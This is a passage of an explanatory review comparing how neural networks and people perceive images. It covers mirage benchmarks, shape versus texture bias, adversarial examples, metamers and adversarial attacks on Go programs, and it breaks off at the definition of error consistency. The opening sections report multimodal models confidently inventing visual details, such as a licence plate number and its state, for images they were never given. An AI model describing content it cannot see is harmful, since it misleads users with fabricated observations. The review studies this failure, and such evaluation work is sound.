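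Researchers wrote 200 questions about pictures and gave them to models without the pictures. Models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. When asked for the number on a licence plate, Gemini 3 Pro gave one and added that the plate was from Texas. The researchers call such a description a mirage. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, later found mirage rates of 57.3% to 75.0% in 14 models.

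Asadi and colleagues then ran four models on six well-known benchmarks, three of them medical, with and without the images or videos. They defined the mirage score as

mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images

On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without images. The average for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks near the top of that range. The critic Marcus called the paper damning in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*.

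The mirage score gives credit for guessing, however. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 70% with images and tosses a coin without them has a mirage score of 71%. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, subtract the accuracy expected from chance, *c*, from both figures:

corrected score = (accuracy without images − *c*) ÷ (accuracy with images − *c*)

For a small open model, two benchmarks had almost equal raw scores, 0.83 and 0.85, but their corrected scores were 0.27 and 0.66. The next table applies both formulas to results that Asadi and colleagues give for MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of four-option questions from 30 academic subjects. Its makers had already removed questions that text-only models could answer.

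| Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |

The corrected scores are lower but still substantial. Asadi and colleagues also state that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them. Their own results include at least one exception. On MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32% without images and 69% with them, a gain of 37 points.

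ReXVQA is a very large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) Qwen2.5, a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters (adjustable weights), on 100,000 of the questions and their answers, without the images. On questions kept out of training, it beat every leading multimodal model they compared it with, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have seen the answers before fine-tuning.

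A model that has never received an X-ray does not read X-rays as a radiologist does, so matching radiologists' performance on this benchmark does not show that a model reads X-rays as they do. The result does not show that the larger models also relied on the text, because the small model had 100,000 training examples from which to learn how ReXVQA's questions and wrong options were written. Neither the larger models nor the radiologists had the same training.

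### Why accuracy fell when models had to guess

Benchmark designers often look for questions that don't need an image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this method with leaving the image out without comment. GPT-5.1 did worse on all three benchmarks when told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, scores were higher without the instruction to guess in 23 subjects, higher with it in five, and equal in two.

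Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model answers cautiously from the obvious clues when it is told to guess, but also draws on hidden patterns in how the benchmark's questions are written when it proceeds as if it had an image. In support, they found that naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy. They say they have not identified the mechanism. The instruction to guess also asked the model to write out a reason, which might account for part of the difference. Whatever the cause, the usual check misses some questions that a model can answer from the text alone.

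The proposed remedy, B-Clean, removes every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without an image. This removed 74–77% of the questions in each of three benchmarks and changed the ranking of the models on two of them. But many of the removed questions may have needed the image, because a model can guess correctly without it. With four options per question, at least one of three models guessing independently at random would answer about 58% of the questions correctly, and B-Clean would remove all of those.

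### Does a model that can answer blind ignore the image?

When a model answers a question correctly without the image, this shows that the image was unnecessary for that question, but not that the model ignores the image when it is there. A radiologist may likewise be able to guess an answer from the question's wording and still look at the X-ray. Asadi and colleagues accept this and do not claim that models never use images. *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that an answer alone does not show whether a model ignored the image it had.

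The B-Clean results are evidence that models often do use the images. GPT-5.1 scored 67.1% with images on the MMMU-Pro questions that it, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro had all failed without them. It scored only 15.4% on the equivalent MicroVQA questions, so its use of images seems to vary greatly with the subject.

Later studies also found large differences between benchmarks. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, gave five models questions from ten areas. At least one model answered 46% of the questions correctly without the image, and images raised accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points, depending on the area. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), 28 models together answered 36% of science questions correctly with images and 21% without, and mentioned the missing image only 9% of the time. Researchers have tried to write newer tests whose questions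 depend on the image. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models scored between 34 and 61 points lower without it.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest result for a current model. Its 522 questions are about things that people infer from a scene at a glance, such as why someone stops running after a bus. The models had to answer in their own words, which makes guessing harder. People scored 93.1%, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the images and videos and 6.6% without them. The model therefore depended on what it was shown.

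Describing an absent image is also a different failure from ignoring one that is present. Ahmed and colleagues trained models to decline when the image was blank or unrelated to the question. On MMStar, a benchmark they had not used in training, this reduced mirages from 38% to 5% of cases with blank or unrelated images, and accuracy with the proper images changed by at most one point. But the models sometimes also declined when the image was valid.

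A more direct test keeps the question fixed and changes the image. Ye and colleagues asked models for the coordinate of a named point in a plot, then moved the point and asked again. A model succeeded on a pair only if it got both answers right, which it couldn't do by ignoring the image and repeating its answer. A small open model, Qwen2.5-VL with 3 billion parameters, succeeded on 45.5% of the pairs, so it was certainly using many of the images.

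Ye and colleagues then trained this model further on geometry problems, rewarding correct answers. In two long runs with real images, its accuracy on the geometry benchmark rose from 17.5% to about 44–45%, while its success on the paired plots, which required finding a point in a picture, fell slightly to about 41%. In a separate experiment, they replaced every training image with a plain grey square. When tested with the real images, the model still gained about half as much accuracy as it did from training on real images. A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, gained nearly four-fifths as much from grey squares, but unlike the smaller model, it improved on the paired plots when trained on real images, by 3.5 points.

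## Do networks recognise objects by texture where people use shape?

Even a network that classifies a photograph by the cow rather than the ground may rely on the pattern of the hide, where a person would rely on the outline. Convolutional networks (CNNs) could classify pictures that kept an object's textures but scrambled its shape, and they did badly on sketches, which have outlines but no texture. These results cast doubt on the once widespread assumption that CNNs combined edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) put shape and texture in conflict to test which one determined a network's answer.

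### The cue-conflict experiment

The researchers started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car and bottle. They also collected 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin or many bottles side by side. They kept only pictures that four CNNs all classified correctly. Then they used style transfer, an algorithm that keeps the layout of one image but gives it the surface patterns of another. This produced 1,280 images, including a cat with elephant skin. In 1,200 of them, the shape and texture came from different categories.

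People saw each image for a fifth of a second, then a burst of visual noise. The noise was meant to limit feedback processing in the brain, because the networks had no feedback processing. People then clicked on one of 16 category icons, having been told that there was no right or wrong answer. The networks classified the same images, and the researchers translated the networks' ImageNet labels into the 16 categories.

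The resulting score is called shape bias:

shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

An answer that names neither the shape's category nor the texture's, such as "car" for the cat with elephant skin, does not count. People had a shape bias of 95.9%, while ResNet-50's was 22.1%, so it followed the texture in nearly four-fifths of the answers that counted. Shape bias was 17.2% for VGG-16, 31.2% for GoogLeNet and 42.9% for AlexNet. AlexNet was the oldest of the four networks and the least accurate on ImageNet, but its shape bias was the closest to people's.

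### Training on stylised images

The preference for texture could have come from the networks' design or their training data. To find out which, Geirhos and colleagues made a new version of ImageNet in which every photograph had the style of a randomly chosen painting. Texture no longer indicated the class, but the overall shape usually remained.

They checked this with a BagNet, a variant of ResNet-50 that can only use small patches of an image. With patches nine pixels wide, the BagNet's top five guesses included the right label for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. When they trained and tested it on stylised images, the figure was 10.0%.

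An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the stylised images had a shape bias of 81%, up from 22%, so the network's design did not force it to prefer texture. It also became more robust to most kinds of image distortion, though not to blurring. But its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 60.2%, compared with 76.1% after normal training. Training on both sets and then fine-tuning on the ordinary photographs raised accuracy to 76.7%.

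Researchers have since changed this preference in other ways, including training on a child-like sequence of images. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) found that a normally trained ResNet-34 still favoured texture. They then trained another ResNet-34 partly to imitate a network that had learned from an event camera, a sensor that records only changes in brightness and so picks out edges. The new network's answers shifted well towards shape, but ImageNet accuracy fell from 73.9% to 69.7%. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a marked shift towards shape in networks whose training included guidance from language.

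### A ratio that ignores most of the answers

Shape bias leaves out every answer that names neither category, so very different networks can have the same score. The table shows three imaginary networks tested on the 1,200 images.

| Network | Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 1,180 | 50% |
| B | 400 | 400 | 400 | 50% |
| C | 400 | 100 | 700 | 80% |

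Network A recognises almost nothing in these images, while B identifies one of the two categories in two-thirds of them. C has a higher shape bias than B only because it is worse at recognising textures; it is no better at recognising shapes.

Networks that are worse at recognising textures or objects can have a higher shape bias. *FlexiViT* (2022) reports that vision transformers that cut images into larger patches had a higher shape bias, mainly because they recognised fewer textures. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) gradually reduced the numerical precision of several ResNets. The networks became less accurate on ordinary photographs, but their shape bias rose, which made them appear more human-like.

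### Objections to the images

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to the design of the experiment:

- The "texture" in the images also carried colour and pieces of shape, such as contours and parts of silhouettes.
- Style transfer put the texture in the background as well as on the object, so the texture category covered more of the image.
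- The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

Good evidence supports the objection about the background. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025) evaluated 86 networks on a version of the test with texture only inside the object's outline, using a measure of shape bias that also counts wrong answers. Scores rose substantially across the networks, by about as much as stylised training raises them, although the networks had not changed.

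The icons could have raised the human score, but they cannot explain the networks' answers, because the networks never saw them. The quality of the textures could have raised the human score too. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures in the images, and used Fleiss' kappa to measure how well they agreed with one another. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures. People may have preferred shape partly because they could not make out some of the textures.

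The measured shape bias also depends on how answers are scored. An ImageNet network shown an image with the shape of a cat and the texture of a dog may rank "rabbit" first among its 1,000 labels. If the test allows only a few categories and "rabbit" isn't one of them, the network's second choice, perhaps "cat", counts as a shape answer. Across many ImageNet-trained CNNs, Kim and colleagues found an average accuracy of 4% for shape and 21% for texture with all labels allowed, which corresponds to a shape bias of 16%. With restricted labels, the averages were 20% for shape and 30% for texture, which corresponds to a shape bias of 40%.

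Their replacement test uses clearer images from 20 categories, ten that people recognise mainly by shape and ten mainly by texture. For each cue, it measures how highly the network ranks the right label among all its labels. ResNet-50 showed no real preference. Texture's share of its combined score was 0.49, compared with a texture preference of 0.77 on the original images. Both people and networks found the new images easier to recognise. But the designers picked categories with a distinctive shape or texture and presented each cue in a pure form, so the result is better evidence of what ResNet-50 can use than of what it does use in an ordinary photograph.

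### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues measured feature reliance, which is how much accuracy falls when one kind of feature is removed from the input. They altered 800 photographs from the same 16 categories. They suppressed texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges. They disrupted global shape, the overall arrangement of an object's parts, by cutting each photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces. Shuffling a 6 × 6 grid also broke up local shape, the form of the parts. They removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale.

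Twenty people took the test and chose from a list of names instead of icons. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| Observer | Without texture | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9 | 96.5 | 76.3 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 79.5 | 83.2 | 27.6 | 92.4 |
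| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7 | 94.3 | 61.8 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN | 92.5 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 96.9 |
| EfficientNet, a CNN | 89.2 | 87.0 | 24.0 | 98.7 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 94.9 | 95.9 | 75.8 | 98.4 |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without texture and 83% without global shape, but only 28% without local shape. The 6 × 6 shuffle used to remove local shape left the textures almost untouched, so a network that recognised objects by texture alone should have kept most of its accuracy. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape. They add that this reliance is not determined by the network's design, since modern training raised the accuracy the same network kept without local shape from 28% to 62%.

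The choice of photographs weakens the conclusion. Burgert and colleagues mostly picked those that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently. Such photographs probably contain several clear cues to the object, in which case removing one cue would impair recognition less than in a typical photograph.

By the researchers' measures, the filter left about half of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Accuracy may therefore have fallen more after the shuffle because networks rely more on shape, or because the shuffle removed more information. The shuffle also disrupted global and local shape together, so the 28% figure does not isolate local shape.

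Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to make the comparison fair. They described every image by a fixed set of measurements of its fine and coarse patterns. From these they calculated *J*, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage done by an alteration is then

damage = 1 − *J*(altered images) ÷ *J*(original images)

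If *J* falls from 2 to 1, for example, the damage is 0.5. The researchers blurred images to suppress texture and warped them to disrupt shape, each at many strengths. They then compared blurring and warping that did similar damage. All five CNNs they tested kept less of their accuracy after blurring than after warping, which suggests that they relied more on texture than on shape.

This reverses the conclusion of Burgert and colleagues, but blurring also softens edges. At a typical setting, one of the researchers' two measures of shape fell to 57% of its original value. The size of the damage also depends on the measures used, which may not match the information that a network or a person needs. Whether CNNs rely more on texture or on shape is still unsettled, and the answer may depend on how researchers remove each one.

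Comparing people with networks on the same altered images avoids much of this problem, because both lose the same information. When texture was removed, the standard ResNet-50 lost about 20% of its accuracy and people lost 2%. When local shape was removed, it lost 72% and people lost 24%. This ordinary CNN therefore depended on texture far more than people did, even though the study's title denies a texture bias. It also depended more on local shape. Part of the gap may come from artefacts such as the edges between shuffled pieces, which could impair a network that had not been trained on them. Burgert and colleagues note that modern training sometimes includes similar alterations, which could explain some of the newer networks' advantage.

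The features a network relies on also vary with the task. Burgert and colleagues found that ResNet-50s trained on medical images depended more on colour, while those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture. Fields and housing estates look like textures from above, so texture may be a sensible way to recognise them.

### Visual anagrams

A network can use local shape without using the shape of the whole object. It might recognise an elephant by a piece of trunk, wherever the trunk is attached. Doshi and colleagues tested sensitivity to the whole shape with visual anagrams, pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other.

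An image generator produced 72 such pairs from nine kinds of animal. A network gets a pair right only if it names both animals, so random guessing succeeds on one pair in 81, or about 1.2%. Ignoring texture does not help, because both pictures have the same texture. Small details where neighbouring pieces meet probably do not help much either, because BagNets can use them and still scored close to chance.

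| Network | Training | ImageNet accuracy | Anagram pairs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | labelled photographs | 61.3% | 5.5% |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | labelled photographs | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | images with text | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| DINOv2-B/14, a vision transformer | images without labels | 84.1% | 61.1% |

ViT-B/16 and SigLIP are vision transformers of the same size with nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet, but SigLIP solved more than three times as many anagrams. Similar accuracy therefore doesn't show that two networks both use whole shapes as people do, since one of these usually fails when only the arrangement distinguishes the animals. The best networks came close to the human score on the anagrams.

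Stylised training greatly increased shape bias but had little or no effect on the anagram score. The same was true of adversarial training, which makes networks resistant to small image changes designed to fool them. A network can therefore learn to ignore texture without learning how an object's parts fit together. Across all 86 networks, the two scores correlated at 0.64, so each accounted for about 41% of the variation in the other.

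Doshi and colleagues also investigated how DINOv2 solved the anagrams by restricting its attention mechanism in one layer at a time. The score fell sharply when each patch in a middle layer could use only its near neighbours, but barely changed when each could use only distant patches. The network was combining information from across the image, as recognising a whole shape requires.

The pictures all have the same black-paint texture and come from a single image generator, so they cover a narrow range of what people can recognise. A larger set of 1,440 pairs ranked the networks in almost the same order, so the ranking is unlikely to be due to chance, but those pairs had the same limitation.

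### Larger networks and vision-language models

Some very large networks have a higher shape bias than most. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports a shape bias of 87% for a 22-billion-parameter network, compared with 20–30% for most vision networks and 96% for people. Training on images paired with text can also raise shape bias. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) found less texture bias in CLIP networks than in those trained on labelled photographs, although the highest shape bias among its CLIP networks was only 46.4%.

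Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) ran the cue-conflict test on vision-language models in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*. When the models chose from a list of categories, their shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%. Most had a stronger shape bias than a CLIP network that many of them used to process images, which scored about 60%. Changing the prompt moved shape bias as low as 49% and as high as 72% without much effect on accuracy. The models had information about both shape and texture and could answer based on either, so a model's measured shape bias depends partly on how the question is worded.

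Models that gave more shape answers still did not recognise shapes as well as people do. Eppel, Bismut and Strugatski (2025), in *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models*, showed models an irregular shape and asked which of three others was the same. When the shapes were rotated and had plain colours, Gemini 1.5 Pro was right 90% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 89%. When the shapes and backgrounds also had varied textures, their scores fell to 58% and 63%. No model reached 80%, while people scored close to 100%. The models did better with outlines of familiar objects, which suggests they relied partly on being able to name the shape. A much simpler network trained for the task scored 100%, so neural networks can do it. Developers have since replaced all of these models.

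Networks with a higher shape bias do not reliably perform better. Using the original cue-conflict test, Kim and colleagues found that ResNet-50s trained in different ways tended to be more accurate on ImageNet if they favoured texture. Among networks of different designs trained in the same way, however, those that favoured shape were more accurate. When the researchers measured the use of each cue separately in the ResNet-50s, more accurate networks were better at using both. This suggests that networks do not improve on ImageNet by replacing texture with shape.

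### Preference and reliance

The cue-conflict test measures a network's preference, which is the cue it follows when shape and texture disagree. Preference can be high while reliance is low, or the reverse, where reliance is how much the network's accuracy depends on a cue when nothing contradicts it. For example, a network might be able to identify every object from shape alone or texture alone, but follow texture when the two disagree. Its shape bias would be 0%, but removing texture from ordinary photographs wouldn't reduce its accuracy, because shape is enough.

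A network might classify objects by shape when the whole outline is visible and by texture when part of the object is hidden. Its shape bias would be 100% on cue-conflict images, which show whole objects. But if half the objects in a set of ordinary photographs were partly hidden, removing texture could halve its accuracy. How much a network relies on a feature depends on what other information is in the photograph, and a test of preference does not measure this dependence.

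Part of the texture claim holds once preference and reliance are separated. When shape and texture conflict, older CNNs trained on ImageNet tend to choose texture where people choose shape, although flaws in the test images exaggerate the difference. An ordinary ResNet-50 also loses much more accuracy than people when texture is removed, and it is poor at recognising objects from the arrangement of their parts. But the evidence does not support the broader claims that CNNs are texture-biased by nature or that they make little use of shape. Training changes both preference and reliance, and some newer networks come close to people on particular tests.

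A network with the same shape bias and the same reliance on features as people might still fail on different photographs. Researchers compare these failures separately, using error consistency. Local shape is also a broad category, so two observers who both depend on it could be using different edges at different scales, including some that a person would never notice.

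## Do networks rely on patterns that people cannot see or would not use?

Adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a network give the wrong answer, are the clearest sign that networks use features invisible to people. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes an altered photograph that still shows a bear but that the network labels "truck". To make such an image, researchers work out how each pixel affects the network's output, then shift the pixels slightly in the directions that favour the wrong label.

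Adding the same pattern flipped upside down has almost no effect on the network, so the errors are not a general reaction to noise. Images made to fool one network often fool others too, even those with a different design or different training data. The changes might work because of a quirk in the networks, or because they carry real information about trucks that people do not notice.

### Training on labels that look wrong

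Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested the second possibility in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They chose a new class for each training photograph, altered the photograph slightly until a standard network gave it that class, and then relabelled it to match. To a person, the altered photographs looked like ordinary pictures with wrong labels, such as a dog labelled "cat".

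The researchers trained new networks on this collection and tested them on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs. If the alterations had only exploited quirks of the first network, the new networks should have learned nothing about real cats.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
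| Altered images, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 gives 10% accuracy. In the bottom row, every dog might be relabelled "cat", so the features people could see consistently pointed to the wrong answer. A network that learned to call anything dog-like a cat would have failed on normal photographs. The networks must therefore have learned a good deal from the alterations, so the alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the new class.

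Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns useful but non-robust features. For a task with two classes, let the label *y* be +1 or −1, and let *f*(*x*) be the strength of a feature in image *x*, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The feature is useful if the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero after an adversary makes the most damaging small change to every image. Suppose two features both have an average of 0.5, and the adversary can lower the first by 0.1 and the second by 0.8. The first is robust because its average is still 0.4, while the second falls to −0.3 and now points to the wrong class on average. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor the first feature over the second.

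The experiment shows that networks can learn from such patterns even when visible features compete with them, but it doesn't measure how much an ordinary network relies on them. Some adversarial examples also contain no useful features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that another researcher, Nakkiran, made adversarial examples from which a new network could not learn to classify normal images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights.

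The test photographs also came from the same source as the training photographs, so some of the invisible patterns could be accidents of the collection, like the hospital markers on the X-rays. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) includes such accidents among the non-robust features, but argues that others are small parts of patterns people recognise, and look meaningless only in isolation. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether we would use these features if we could see them. We might use a pattern that really belongs to cats, in which case the network's rule would not be a mistake, and the network would differ from us in what it can detect.

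### Can people read adversarial images?

Several researchers have questioned whether people are blind to these patterns. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people 48 of the meaningless patterns described earlier, which researchers call "fooling" images. Each image came with two labels, the network's and one taken at random from another image. Participants picked the network's label 74% of the time, and 98% of participants picked it more often than expected by chance. When participants had all 48 labels to choose from, 88% still picked the network's label more often than expected by chance.

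The last figure counts the people who agreed with the network, but Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) point out in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that matching the network on two of the 48 images was enough to be counted. By this method, about 45% of blindfolded participants would appear to agree with the network. Dujmović and colleagues instead calculated the average share of images on which people and the network agreed, and ran new experiments with ten of the images.

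| Labels to choose from | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Network's label and a random one | 74% | 50% |
| Network's first and second choices | 62% | 50% |
| All 48 labels | 10% | 2% |
| Network's label and three random ones (ten images) | 50% | 25% |
| Network's label and three that also suit the image (ten images) | 28.5% | 25% |

In the bottom row, for example, the network labelled a glowing orange curve "volcano", and the other options were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". People could tell that the image looked like something orange and glowing, but could rarely tell which label the network had chosen. The network had chosen from all 1,000 ImageNet labels and was more than 99% confident. The researchers picked the competing labels to be tempting, so 28.5% probably understates agreement in general, just as random labels overstate it. On another set of images, which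 resembled television static, people agreed with the network about as often as they would by guessing.

Veerabadran and colleagues tested whether people respond to subtle changes in ordinary photographs. Fooling images cannot test this because they contain no real object. People had as long as they liked to compare two versions of the same photograph, one altered to make networks favour, for example, "cat" and the other "truck". The photograph itself showed neither. People chose the version that looked more like a cat, or more like a truck.

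When images were changed by at most two steps on the 0–255 pixel intensity scale, people chose the version that the networks favoured on 52% of trials. With 389 participants, this was a statistically reliable difference from the 50% expected by chance. A network that the researchers had not used to make the images chose the same version 85.3% of the time. Across four sizes of change, up to 16 steps, people's choices shifted by an average of about five to seven percentage points.

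So people can detect the patterns to some extent, and their errors lean in the same direction as the networks'. But a feature that can reverse a network's answer has very little influence on a person's. With the smallest changes, the network's preference was more than ten times as far from chance as people's, and people showed even this slight preference only when they could not answer from the photograph itself. When asked to classify a single altered image, they made few errors, even with the largest changes.

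The limits of human eyesight probably do not explain the whole difference between people and networks. Dujmović and colleagues note that researchers have also fooled networks by changing an image's colours or an object's pose. People can easily see these changes but do not use them to decide what the object is.

### Inputs that are identical to a network

Adversarial examples look the same to people but change a network's response. Researchers can also look for the reverse by using metamers, which are physically different inputs that produce the same response. For example, a mixture of red and green light looks the same to people as pure yellow light. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for networks by adjusting random noise until the activity in a chosen layer almost matched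 that produced by a natural photograph. All later layers then matched too, so the network gave both images the same label.

A network has to ignore some differences between images to recognise objects, such as changes in lighting. If it ignores the same differences as people, people should still recognise the object in a metamer, an image made to produce nearly the same response in one of the network's layers as the original photograph. Feather and colleagues had about 20 people per experiment sort the images into 16 categories, where guessing would be right about 6% of the time. For ten standard vision networks, people easily recognised metamers from early layers, which closely resembled the original photographs. Recognition was worse for metamers from deeper layers and near chance for those from the last layers, many of which looked like noise. Two networks that recognise spoken words gave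 similar results.

The type of training made a large difference in some cases.

| Network or training | How well people recognised the metamers |
|---|---|
| Standard training with labels | near chance in the last layers |
| Training without labels | sometimes better in middle layers, but close to chance at the end |
| Stylised images, which reduce texture bias | no better than standard training |
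| Random changes to training images | much less benefit than adversarial training |
| Adversarial training | clearly better, but still worse than natural images in late layers |
| Design changed to reduce aliasing, the distortion that arises when fine detail is sampled too coarsely | much better in middle layers, little better at the end |

Networks that performed better did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Across 26 vision networks, how well people recognised a network's metamers did not correlate significantly with how well the network handled distorted or unusual images. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, those that were harder to fool did not have significantly more recognisable metamers either. These results count against the inference that networks compute in a more human-like way as their performance improves, at least for these measures of performance.

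Other networks usually failed to recognise a standard network's late-layer metamers too, so some of what a network ignores seems to be specific to that network. By contrast, the non-robust features in the Ilyas experiment were useful to networks of several designs.

People might have peculiarities of their own, but nobody can test this in the same way because it would require detailed access to brain activity. Feather and colleagues reply that changes to training and design greatly reduced the networks' peculiarities, so a recognition system need not have them. That is a fair point about what is possible, but it does not show that people have none. Metamers are also unlike anything in a normal test set. They show what a network's layers fail to distinguish, and a network can do badly on this test while classifying ordinary photographs well.

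### The smallest recognisable image

In *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016) found the sharp drop, mentioned earlier, in people's recognition of shrinking image patches. They repeatedly cropped photographs or reduced their resolution until most people could no longer name the object. In one pair of images that Ullman showed in *Minimal Images Class*, a slight reduction lowered the share of people who recognized the object from 93% to 3%.

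Ullman and colleagues defined the "recognition gap" as the share of people who recognised the smallest usable image minus the share who recognised a reduced version of it. The gap averaged 0.71 for people and 0.14 for computer vision systems on the same images.

When Funke and colleagues let a network select its own images, its gap was 0.99. Part of that gap comes from the method, which stops only when the next reduction would take recognition below 50%. The same kind of selection had raised the human gap of 0.71 in the original study. The two figures also measure different things, since the human gap is a difference between shares of people and the network's is a difference in its confidence.

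Fonaryov and Lindenbaum (2020), in *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch*, also found sharp drops in recognition when they defined minimal images for algorithms, so such drops are not unique to human vision. People can also show a small gap when the images do not suit them, as in another study that Funke and colleagues discuss, where a machine had selected the fragments.

### Superhuman programs that lose to odd strategies

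In the board game Go, the best programs have long been far stronger than human champions, so their failures can't be explained by lesser ability, as critics could explain many of the differences between networks' vision and people's. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, the adversary, purely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary won 97% of 1,000 games against a version of KataGo that examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. At ten million positions per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

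The adversary played Go badly enough to lose to amateurs, but it beat KataGo because KataGo misjudged the safety of large groups of its own stones that formed a ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the group. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Other strong Go programs had the same weakness.

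KataGo's developers then added positions of this kind to its training. The original adversary lost all 50 games in one test against the repaired program, but after further training it won 47% of its games. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this repair, along with two other repairs, training new adversaries against each.

| Attempted repair | Positions examined per move | Games won by a new adversary |
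|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against new adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |
| A vision transformer in place of a convolutional network | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs did protect the programs against adversaries they had already met, and made new adversaries harder to train. One adversary won 81% of games against the program from the nine-round repair when that program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. But the new adversaries in the table all exploited variations on the same ring. People find these variations about equally easy to handle, while the programs had to learn them almost one at a time. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the programs lack a feature that amateurs learn easily. The transformer's failure suggests that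 the convolutional design is not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program learns by playing against itself and so may never explore such positions.

The contest was unfair to KataGo in one respect, because an adversary can train against a frozen copy of a program indefinitely, while a human champion would notice a repeated trick and adapt. Nobody has searched for a champion's weaknesses in this way. But this does not explain why KataGo misjudged the positions, when a novice can learn to defend against the strategy from a simple explanation. KataGo's results against professionals show great competence at Go, but they did not reveal how much its way of judging whether stones were safe differed from a person's.

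## Do networks and people fail on the same images?

A network and a person can rely on different features and still classify nearly every ordinary photograph correctly. Their mistakes may reveal the difference. If a person fails on partly hidden dogs and a network fails on dogs in odd lighting, the two probably use different information, even if they make the same number of mistakes. Researchers therefore show people and networks the same difficult images and compare their errors image by image.

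### Error consistency

Two accurate observers will both be right about most images even if they have nothing else in common, so a raw count of agreements is misleading. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency that corrects for this. It applies Cohen's kappa (κ), a statistic that social scientists use to compare people's answers, to whether each response was right or wrong:

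κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

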